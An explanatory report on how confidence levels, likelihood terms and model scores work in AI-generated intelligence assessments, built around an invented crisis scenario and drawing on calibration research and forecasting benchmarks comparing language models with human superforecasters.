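# Confidence and Signalling in Machine-Generated Intelligence Assessments During Crises

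## What is a machine-generated intelligence assessment, and what does its confidence level mean?

An intelligence assessment is a judgement that an intelligence service gives to a decision-maker about something the decision-maker cannot observe directly, such as where another state keeps its missiles or what its government intends to do with them. A machine-generated assessment is one that an AI system produced wholly or mainly, whether or not a person reviewed it before it went out. By 2025 at least one US agency was circulating intelligence products that no person had worked on. Such products matter most in a crisis, meaning a confrontation between states in which leaders think war has become a real possibility and have little time to decide.

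In an invented case, two neighbours, Orland and Veska, are in dispute over a strait. At three in the morning, the president of Orland receives one line: "A Veskan attack within 48 hours is likely, moderate confidence." Some hours earlier, a satellite had passed over a Veskan garrison. Image-recognition software marked fourteen objects outside the garages as missile launchers and gave the clearest of them a score of 0.93. A language model, which is software that generates text, wrote the line from those detections, intercepted messages and a week of Veskan newspapers. A duty officer forwarded it unchanged.

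The word "likely" gives the likelihood, which is how probable the attack is. "Moderate confidence" looks exactly like an analyst's rating of analytic confidence, which is a grade of low, moderate or high for the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, not a probability of the event. The 0.93 is a model score, a number that an AI system computes internally for one of its outputs, and the president never sees it. The text a language model writes can also include a confidence level, as a number or in words, which is called stated confidence. Nobody graded the evidence in the Orland case, so the words "moderate confidence" are only stated confidence.

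If Orland mobilises and Veska had planned no attack, the warning was a false alarm, while an attack that comes without warning is a miss. A single case cannot show whether "likely" was the right word, because likely events often don't happen. People who evaluate forecasters therefore look for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies over many cases. Events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. An estimate also needs a starting point, usually the base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable situations. If one in twenty Veskan mobilisations has ended in an attack, the base rate is 5%, and the new evidence has to be strong to justify raising the estimate to "likely".

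### From the sensor to the president

Martin's *AI and expertise*, published under a pen name by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as delegation. Leaders rely on an intelligence service to gather information and interpret it for them. When the service uses AI, it delegates part of that work again, and it can do so at nearly every stage from satellite collection to the report the president reads.

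The best public account of the early stages comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed NGA in 2025, compared its searches with face matching at airports. When an airport camera matches a traveller with a passport, the face fills about 80% of the picture. The objects NGA searches for fill about 0.02%, and their owners are trying to hide them. The agency runs its imagery through trained models, a step called inference, and the models return detections. For targeting, the task is to tell combatants from non-combatants. For warning, it is to find departures from the baseline of earlier observations. This definition of warning is awkward in a crisis, because much of what a frightened state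 does departs from its baseline, including what it does to protect itself.

Detections then go out as tip-offs and alerts to collectors and other systems as well as to analysts, according to NGA's official page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence). A detection can therefore influence where sensors are pointed next, before any analyst has judged what it means. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described the workflow at a conference in June 2026, which MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reported. Computer vision processes the images first and helps the analyst know which ones to look at. The analyst interprets their contents, and the agency turns those observations into structured data and feeds them back to the AI systems. This saves a great deal of time, but no one may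 ever look at an image that the software ranks low, and a miss at that stage would be hard to notice later in the process.

Language models come in at the next stage, when text from many sources has to be turned into a judgement. In a speech on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency's planned tools will help draft key judgements, edit them for clarity and compare drafts with its standards of analysis, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The CIA's 2025 tests included translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays reporting by Politico. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that NGA was running at least three tests of multimodal models, which connect what a vision model finds in an image with text. In principle, one such system could handle every step from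 analysing an image to writing a paragraph of an assessment.

AI can also be used before the material reaches an agency. NGA buys unclassified analysis from companies under a programme called Luno. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* quotes the official in charge as saying that 85 to 90 per cent of those contracts use some form of AI.

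The traditional safeguard is for an analyst to review the result before release. The value of this review depends on what the analyst can still check and how well he or she resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The duty officer in Orland had a finished sentence and could not easily check it against the images. The president may also count the imagery report, the draft assessment and a commercial supplier's alert as three independent sources, even if they all come from one detection.

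### Launchers, intentions and forecasts

The line about Veska combines three different kinds of claim. "Launchers have moved" is a detection, a statement about the physical world that another photograph could confirm. "Veska means to attack" is an inference of intent, about a government decision that no sensor records. "Veska will attack within 48 hours" is a forecast, which can be wrong even when the inference of intent was right, because governments sometimes postpone attacks or back out of them.

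British practice reflects part of this division. Defence Intelligence, the UK military's intelligence organisation, distinguishes insight, which explains something that has happened, from foresight, which predicts what might happen next. It published foresight like that in the Orland case when it posted President Putin's invasion plan on Twitter a week before Russian forces entered Ukraine in 2022. The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) also asks the country's analysts, in its common analytical standards, to separate judgements based on available information from those based exclusively on assumptions. A detection relies mostly on available information. Inferring an intended attack from moved launchers depends heavily on assumptions about why Veska moves launchers.

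A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on that step. Suppose, generously, that 0.93 really is the probability that the launchers have moved. Suppose also that Veska attacks within 48 hours in 30% of the cases where it moves launchers and in 5% of the cases where it does not. The probability of an attack is then

0.93 × 0.30 + 0.07 × 0.05 ≈ 0.28.

So a detection that looks nearly certain supports a forecast of about 28%, which US and British analysts would both call "unlikely". For the forecast to reach 55%, where "likely" begins, the chance of attack given movement would have to be about 59%. That number has to come from knowledge of Veska's past conduct, doctrine and politics, because no image contains it. A language model that writes "likely" has supplied it somehow, usually without showing where it came from.

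Veska's purposes also complicate the inference. A signal is a statement or act meant to tell another state something about one's intentions or resolve, such as a speech that threatens war. An index is evidence that observers trust because they think it is hard to fake, and the standard example is the movement of forces. A costly signal is one that observers believe because a state that did not mean it would find it too burdensome to send. Calling up reservists for months might qualify. The movement of the fourteen launchers could be any of these. Veska may have rolled them out in daylight so that Orland's satellites would see them, or it may have dispersed them for fear of being struck first, and the satellite images would look much the same in either case.

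### What "likely" covers

US analysts take their terms for likelihood from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which is maintained by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) and appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Both standards divide the range of likelihood into seven bands.

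| US terms (Directive 203) | US range | UK term (Probability Yardstick) | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
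| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

The American and British scales differ most on "unlikely". An American analyst who thinks an attack has a 42% chance will write "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same estimate will write "realistic possibility", which would probably lead ministers to a different discussion. "Likely" reaches up to 80% on the American scale and only about 75% on the British one. The American bands share their edges, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", while the British bands have gaps of about five points between them. Only the American scale has a term for a 50% chance.

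Even within one country, "likely" covers a wide range of probabilities. Under Directive 203, an attack is "likely" whether its probability is 56%, a little better than even, or 79%, odds of almost four to one.

The UK government prefers words to numbers on the grounds that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than the analyst has. The same concern applies to machines, which produce figures to two decimal places whatever the quality of their inputs. Words can have the opposite problem of being too imprecise, because a term stands for a probability range only if the writer uses that range to choose it. A language model has learned "likely" from newspapers, novels and American and British documents together. Unless its developers make it settle on a probability first and then look up the term, its "likely" need not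 correspond to 55–80% or any other range.

The deadline matters as much as the likelihood word. ODNI asks analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, and the "48 hours" in the Orland line gives the timing. A warning that Veska "is likely to attack", with no date, could never be proved wrong, so nobody could use it to check calibration.

### What "moderate confidence" adds

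Two forecasts can give the same likelihood but differ in how easily new evidence would change them. Suppose one analyst estimates a 65% chance of attack because 13 of 20 comparable confrontations ended in one, and another gives the same estimate because 130 of 200 did. If five more cases come to light, all peaceful, the first estimate falls to 13 in 25, or 52%, which moves it from "likely" to "roughly even chance". The second falls to 130 in 205, or 63%, and remains "likely". Analytic confidence is meant to convey this difference. The UK government describes it as the soundness and stability of the foundations beneath the likelihood, and adds that it can explain how susceptible a judgement is to change.

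British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low using a tool that covers three criteria: the information base (the sources), analytical rigour (how carefully the analysts examined those sources), and the complexity and volatility of the situation, including how fast it is changing. Orland's report would rate poorly on all three because the physical evidence is one satellite pass, nobody tested the possibility that the launchers were out for an exercise, and the situation is changing by the hour. A crisis tends to lower confidence through its complexity and volatility, however good the sources are. With the rating, analysts should state where the remaining uncertainty lies and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

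ODNI gives less detail. An analyst's confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive does not define the boundaries between low, moderate and high confidence. To avoid confusion, it bars a product from stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The Orland line breaks this rule. A compliant version would be: "Veska will likely attack within 48 hours. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because two intercepted orders support the imagery, although we have no reporting from inside the Veskan cabinet." The added clauses contain most of what a president could use.

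Readers can easily confuse confidence with likelihood because the two mean the same thing in ordinary speech. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a teaching text on US intelligence estimates, gives the example of a fan who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl. In an estimate, "highly confident" cannot mean "very likely", because estimates have separate terms for probability. Nor should readers treat "likely" as closer to an even chance because the confidence is only moderate. The analyst should already have accounted for the weakness of the evidence when choosing "likely".

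That last point also shows that the two measures are not fully independent. When evidence is thin, the probability should stay close to the base rate. "Almost certain, low confidence" is therefore close to a contradiction when the event is rare, and a reader who sees it in a machine's output has good reason to suspect that the software chose the two phrases separately.

Human practice is looser than the official frameworks suggest. Isaksen and McNaught, in *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence* (2019), describe three pillars of a current assessment: a letter-and-number code for the reliability of each source and the credibility of its information, a subjective probability, and a level of confidence. They found no established protocol for eliciting probabilities from analysts and no framework for deriving a consistent measure of confidence. Most of the ten senior Norwegian users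 of intelligence and eight analysts they interviewed found uncertainty hard to conceptualise analytically, though this is a small sample from one country. A machine that imitates the language of analytic confidence is therefore using terms that the profession has not fully defined.

It can also be unclear whose confidence an assessment expresses. Directive 203 applies to every analytic product of the US agencies, which appears to include machine-written ones, but it refers throughout to the analyst's confidence and understanding. When software produces the phrase "moderate confidence", the president cannot tell from the words how it was chosen. There are at least three possibilities. An analyst may have read the evidence and chosen the grade. A program may have applied a fixed rule, such as "moderate" for any judgement with two independent sources. Or the language model may have written the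 phrase because assessments of this kind usually include a confidence level. Only the first is analytic confidence in the directive's sense, though a good rule could come close to it.

### Why a model score is neither

The 0.93 from the image software looks like a probability, since it lies between zero and one. In a common design the software computes a raw number for each label it knows and converts these into shares:

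score for a label = e^(its raw number) ÷ the sum of e^(raw number) over all the labels.

Suppose the labels are "missile launcher", "fuel lorry" and "crane", with raw numbers 4.2, 1.2 and 0.5. The exponentials are about 66.7, 3.3 and 1.6, and the launcher's share of the total is 0.93. The shares must add up to one. The list has no label for an inflatable decoy, so a decoy's score is divided among these three labels, and most of it may well go to "missile launcher".

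The formula does not guarantee calibration. Training rewards the software for giving the right label a high share on the training images, and a model can do that well even if the labels to which it gives a 0.93 share are correct 80% or 99% of the time. Engineers can measure the discrepancy on test images and rescale the scores to correct it. The correction holds for images like the test images, but snow, new camouflage or a different satellite may undo it, and a crisis is likely to bring conditions that the test set lacked.

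Even a perfectly calibrated score would give the probability that an object is present in a patch of an image, whereas the president is asking about the probability of an attack. Nor does the score measure analytic confidence, because it doesn't reflect how current or reliable the evidence is. The software would return the same 0.93 whether the photograph was ten minutes or ten days old, and even if Veska had parked the launchers there so that the satellite would photograph them.

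The volume of detections adds to the difficulty. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of millions of detections a day at NGA. Even if the confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, a million detections scored at 0.93 would include about 70,000 mistakes.

Language models also have internal scores, and these relate even less directly to the subject of the assessment. At each step the model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. A high score for the word "likely" means the word fits the sentence. The score could be high because the evidence in the prompt supports that judgement, or because warnings about troop movements in the training text tend to use the word.

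Officials also use "confidence" to mean confidence about what an object is. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he wants several overlapping sources to produce a "high-confidence, positive identification" of a target. If a staff officer copies "high confidence" from an imagery report into a paragraph about Veska's plans, the phrase changes meaning, because it now describes a judgement about plans rather than the identification of an object.

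### What agencies have put into use

NGA gave the clearest public evidence that machine-made intelligence reaches leaders. In early June 2025 Whitworth told a conference in Washington that the agency now puts a standard frame with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around every AI-generated product. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports his explanation that commanders, the defence secretary and the president should know that no person has touched what they are looking at, so that they can assess it and perhaps ask more questions. The frame includes a matrix that shows which part of the work a machine did, such as exploiting the image (extracting information from it) or only disseminating the product. Software also fills in the matrix. Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 members of the US intelligence community to label products this way routinely.

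The label discloses how a product was made but, going by its public description, not how often products of that kind turn out to be wrong. The error rate would be more useful to a president in a crisis. In the same talk, Whitworth called for some humility on the machine's side and named warning, targeting and the safety of navigation as work in which a human may need to double-check the model. The Orland line is a warning, so by his account it belongs to the class of products where full automation is hardest to justify.

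The CIA followed in April 2026, when Ellis disclosed in his speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of how much the machine did vary. Defense One, whose reporter was in the room, says Ellis credited AI with generating the report, and its wording places the event in 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement, and The Decoder, following Politico, describes it as fully autonomous. These stronger versions may be right, but Defense One's wording would also fit a report that a machine drafted and a person approved. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how far to trust such a report.

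Ellis described his plans in more detail than he described the report. The CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. They will help with drafting and flag trends, but Ellis insisted that they will not do the analysts' thinking. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents and the CIA to treat the tools as an "autonomous mission partner". That role goes well beyond help with editing, and his assurance about the analysts' thinking may not hold by then.

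Later statements from Washington all favour faster adoption. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026), an article in a trade publication, reports that a presidential national security memorandum ordered the intelligence agencies in June 2026 to buy AI faster. The CIA has since reorganised its digital directorate and opened an office to deal with companies. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications, plans a new AI centre as part of a restructuring that, according to an unnamed source, is due to begin in October 2026 and reach full capacity in January 2027. In remarks quoted in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued that a "risk-free approach" to new technology does not exist and that the agency cannot wait for one. *Rear Adm. Michael Baker* (Edwards,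 2026) reports that Baker already uses AI agents in his own work at NGA.

There is a serious case for using AI in intelligence assessment. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a British research report, points out that AI can process far more data than human analysts and find patterns they would miss, and argues that a service that declines to use it risks breaching its own duty of comprehensive coverage. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the US agencies could become obsolete if they don't change. Neither argument depends on the machines being well calibrated. A detector with many false alarms can still be worth having if analysts use it to decide which images to open first, but it is much more dangerous when its output goes straight to a leader.

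Most of the published performance figures measure speed. In his May 2025 speech, Whitworth reported that NGA Maven, the agency's system for finding objects in imagery and video, had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024, and that the delay in running its models had fallen by 80% in a year. He said that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg using Maven tools had matched or beaten the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand people, and that the best measure of the year was how quickly the agency ran inference. The only one of these statistics about mistakes was a 35% reduction in data entry errors under a new system for maritime safety messages, which is a relative figure for clerical work. By then NGA had also begun to accredit models and had approved two. It presents accreditation as a standardised framework for evaluation, so the models have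 presumably been tested, but the announcement gave no scores.

No false-alarm or miss rates for machine-generated assessments appear to be public, whether for detections, inferences of intent or forecasts. NGA declined to release an image of its label or the full text of the disclosures. Outsiders also do not know what the CIA's report was about, who received it or what checks it went through, or whether any leader has yet received a machine-written forecast of an attack. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an opponent who knew how often a detector missed covered launchers could use that information to hide its own. But the president of Orland would need those rates to judge how much to trust the assessment on the desk.

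## How well does machine confidence match what happens?

To check a confidence level, an evaluator needs a record of many earlier forecasts from the same system and their outcomes. No agency appears to have published such a record, but researchers have tested commercial language models on thousands of questions with known answers, and the organisers of public forecasting contests have scored AI systems on forecasts made before the outcomes were known. By September 2026 the best of those systems were forecasting about as well as very good human forecasters. It is much less clear that their confidence figures would be as reliable in a confrontation like the one between Orland and Veska.

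### How to measure calibration

The reliability diagram is the easiest measure to read. An evaluator sorts forecasts into bins by their stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). Each bin becomes a point on a graph, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system produces points along the diagonal. If the forecasts in the top bin average 90% but only 60% of the events happened, that point lies far below the diagonal.

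Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

ECE = sum over the bins of (the bin's share of all forecasts) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|.

The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026). It also does not show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula uses absolute values. Researchers therefore often also report average confidence minus average accuracy, which is positive when a system is overconfident.

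The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who gives 50% every time scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

Suppose Orland's software puts the chance of attack at 90% in every case it flags, and an attack follows in 60% of them. Its Brier score is

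0.60 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.40 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.

Had the software given 60% each time, the score would have been

0.60 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.40 × (0.60 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

The overconfident version does worse than forecasting 50% every time. Nearly all of its error comes from the cases where no attack followed, because each of those adds 0.81 while each correct warning adds only 0.01.

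The 60% version is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every case the same probability, so it can't help the president decide which alarm to act on. What it lacks is discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. Imagine another program that gives 90% in half of the cases and 30% in the other half, and suppose that attacks follow at exactly those rates. Attacks still follow 60% of the time overall, but now the president knows which alarms are the dangerous ones. A standard decomposition of the Brier score separates the two qualities:

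Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error.

The outcome variance is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency.

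| Invented system | Outcome variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 90% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Always gives 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gives 90% or 30%, correctly | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because the variance term differs. If 5% of mobilisations end in an attack, a forecaster who always says "5%" will score 0.0475. That looks very good next to the figures in the table, even though the forecaster never warned of an attack. A fair test compares a system with others on the same questions, or at least with a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

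### A record kept by human analysts

Intelligence organisations rarely check how accurate their forecasts are, but a Canadian office did, and Mandel and Barnes (2014) analysed the results in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. The 15 analysts of the office's Middle East and Africa Division wrote their reports between March 2005 and December 2011 for senior clients across the Canadian government. In internal drafts, they attached a number to most of their forecasts, on a nine-step scale from 0 to 10 out of 10, but they left the numbers out of the finished reports. In one forecast, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the division later recorded what had happened.

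The 1,514 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, which breaks down as 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016. Their discrimination was remarkably high. Mandel and Barnes calculate that the forecasts accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, against about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Another measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had been given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.94.

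The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They gave probabilities closer to 50% than their knowledge justified, more so on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains this, because analysts have to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical readers, and they know the consequences of a confident mistake. Language models go through no such review unless somebody builds an equivalent into their training or use.

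The score slightly overstates the analysts' accuracy. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for the coders to settle, and counting those as partly right or unknown raises the Brier score to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used verbal probabilities that the researchers could translate into numbers. It again found very good calibration and underconfidence. These results are strong, but they come from one office covering two regions. The variance of 0.240 implies that the forecast events happened roughly 40% or 60% of the time, so most of them cannot have been rare ones such as the outbreak of a war.

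### Where a machine's figure comes from

A classifier score, such as the 0.93 for a missile launcher, is one of several kinds of confidence figure an AI system can produce. Decoys or unfamiliar conditions can distort it. Neural networks are also routinely overconfident, according to earlier research reviewed in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026).

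An engineer can look at the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the prompt is "Will Veska attack within 48 hours? Answer yes or no", and the model assigns 0.70 to "yes", 0.20 to "no" and the rest to other words. Counting only the two permitted answers, "yes" gets 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or 78%. Rewording the question can change this figure, but it is still informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a measure computed from these word probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. However, companies often withhold the probabilities from customers who use their models over the internet, so those customers have only the text to work with.

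Stated confidence is part of that text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. The weakness is most obvious in small models. When researchers simply asked models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give their confidence as a percentage, more than 90% of the replies were close to the maximum, whether or not the answer was correct.

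The problem may lie partly in how the model puts its internal estimate into words. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that a model's internal activity has one pattern for how likely an answer is to be correct and a separate, unrelated pattern for the confidence the model states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read the internal estimate and adjust the stated figure to match it, which substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested. An agency could do this only with a model whose internal workings it can access.

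The remaining method counts agreement. Engineers ask the model the same question 20 times, and if 18 answers predict an attack, they report 90% confidence. This measures how stable the answer is. If the model mistakes a defensive dispersal of launchers for preparation to attack, it will probably do so in most of the 20 runs, and the agreement will look like strong evidence. Using several different models is better, provided that their mistakes differ.

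### Post-training, changed conditions and shared errors

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to give answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. Post-training can disturb calibration, because raters may prefer an assured answer to a hesitant one. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings distorts a model's internal probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* mentions a 2023 study in which the stated confidence of models trained this way could be better calibrated than their internal probabilities, though it was still too high when researchers asked for it in the plainest way. Developers can also reward a model with a proper scoring rule, which penalises unjustified certainty. The quality of a model's confidence figures therefore depends on what the developer rewarded, and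 a buyer cannot infer it just from knowing that the model was post-trained.

Changed conditions are a more general threat, because a system's calibration depends on the cases it is given. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that even an informative self-assessment gets worse when the questions become less familiar. Time alone can have this effect. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a test in which models' performance on true-or-false questions about the news fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Access to recent documents reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

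New reports help only if the model gives them enough weight. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites earlier research finding that language models usually revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrives. If Veska's cabinet changed course at midnight, such a model could still give a probability close to the previous day's at three in the morning.

Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from a US national laboratory, distinguish uncertainty caused by real randomness from uncertainty that more information could reduce. A single percentage combines both kinds. The president of Orland would want to know which kind a figure of 60% reflects, because another satellite pass can reduce only the second.

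Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their mistakes overlap. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models from the Claude and Qwen families the same 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.62 for events that the researchers classed as later than the models' training data, and 0.42 for earlier events. The increase was concentrated among the four Claude models.

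A standard formula gives a feeling for the size of the problem. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, then averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts would. With six models and a correlation of 0.62, that is 6 ÷ 4.1, or about one and a half. This is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues measured the correlation of squared errors, and some of it simply reflects surprising events that would have caught anyone out. But if six models unanimously warn Orland of an attack, the president should not count six witnesses.

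### Tests of stated confidence

In the broadest recent test, Michael and colleagues registered their plan in advance and gave 11 models six sets of questions, including science trivia, law-school logic puzzles and reading passages. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. Difficulty had a strong effect, with most models underconfident on the easy science and reading questions and overconfident on the logic puzzles.

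The LifeEval question set varied the difficulty of a single task. Each model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. The true probability came from official life tables. In the hardest version, which required a guess within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

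Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, did much better on this task. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 53.4% confidence and scored 53.8%, while Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model from Anthropic, stated 79.8% and scored 53.0%. All 11 models were at least a generation old when the results came out in May 2026.

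*ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, covered newer models and found an even wider spread. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions include some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, a model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both did better, at 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 tended towards underconfidence. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, despite being one of Google's most recent releases. It scored badly because nearly all of its stated confidence was either around 25% or above 80%.

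The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model that knows more will score better even if its calibration is no better. The human comparison was a single volunteer, who had a minute per question and scored 0.105. Still, the scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, so a statement that a language model is 90% confident means little unless the reader knows which model it is and what kind of question it was tested on.

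Forecasting differs from trivia because the answer doesn't exist yet. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that leading models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated prediction market.

All of these researchers asked for numbers, so their results do not show how often events that a model calls "likely" happen. Measuring that requires collecting the forecasts in which the system used "likely" and counting how many came true. Choosing the wrong band is a bigger problem than the width of the official bands. If a writer correctly uses "likely" for a 79% chance and the reader takes it as 67.5%, the middle of the American band, the misreading adds (0.79 − 0.675)², or about 0.013, to the expected Brier score. Using "very likely" for a 60% chance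 adds several times as much.

### Forecasts of world events

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the longest-running comparison of machines with top human forecasters. Half of its overall score comes from "dataset" questions, generated by software from sources such as share prices and counts of conflict events. The other half comes from "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests.

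*ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found superforecasters clearly ahead of language models. They still led in October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a score of 0.102 for a preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20, which was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters' score, and projected that the gap would close in November 2026.

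The gap seems to have closed sooner. In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and combines forecasts from several models. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, so the data provide little reason to think its accuracy differs from the superforecasters'. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so it remains quite possible that the superforecasters are more accurate than those systems.

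The comparison between superforecasters and machines is indirect. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their scores with those of machines on different, later questions. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without teams, which are part of what makes them good. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but both criticisms seem fair.

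Its most serious criticism is that some models copied the current market price when the prompt included it. The correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices was 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every forecaster with the price it had received. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested as of 11 August 2026 had beaten the price by more than luck could explain, after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching a good market is something of an achievement, but often no market will exist for the question the president of Orland needs answered. If one does exist, a machine forecast that follows its price is not an independent estimate.

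Metaculus runs forecasting contests in which humans and machines answer the same questions. Its team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, by a larger margin in the last two quarters than in the first two. Metaculus (2026) expected AI models to pass the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

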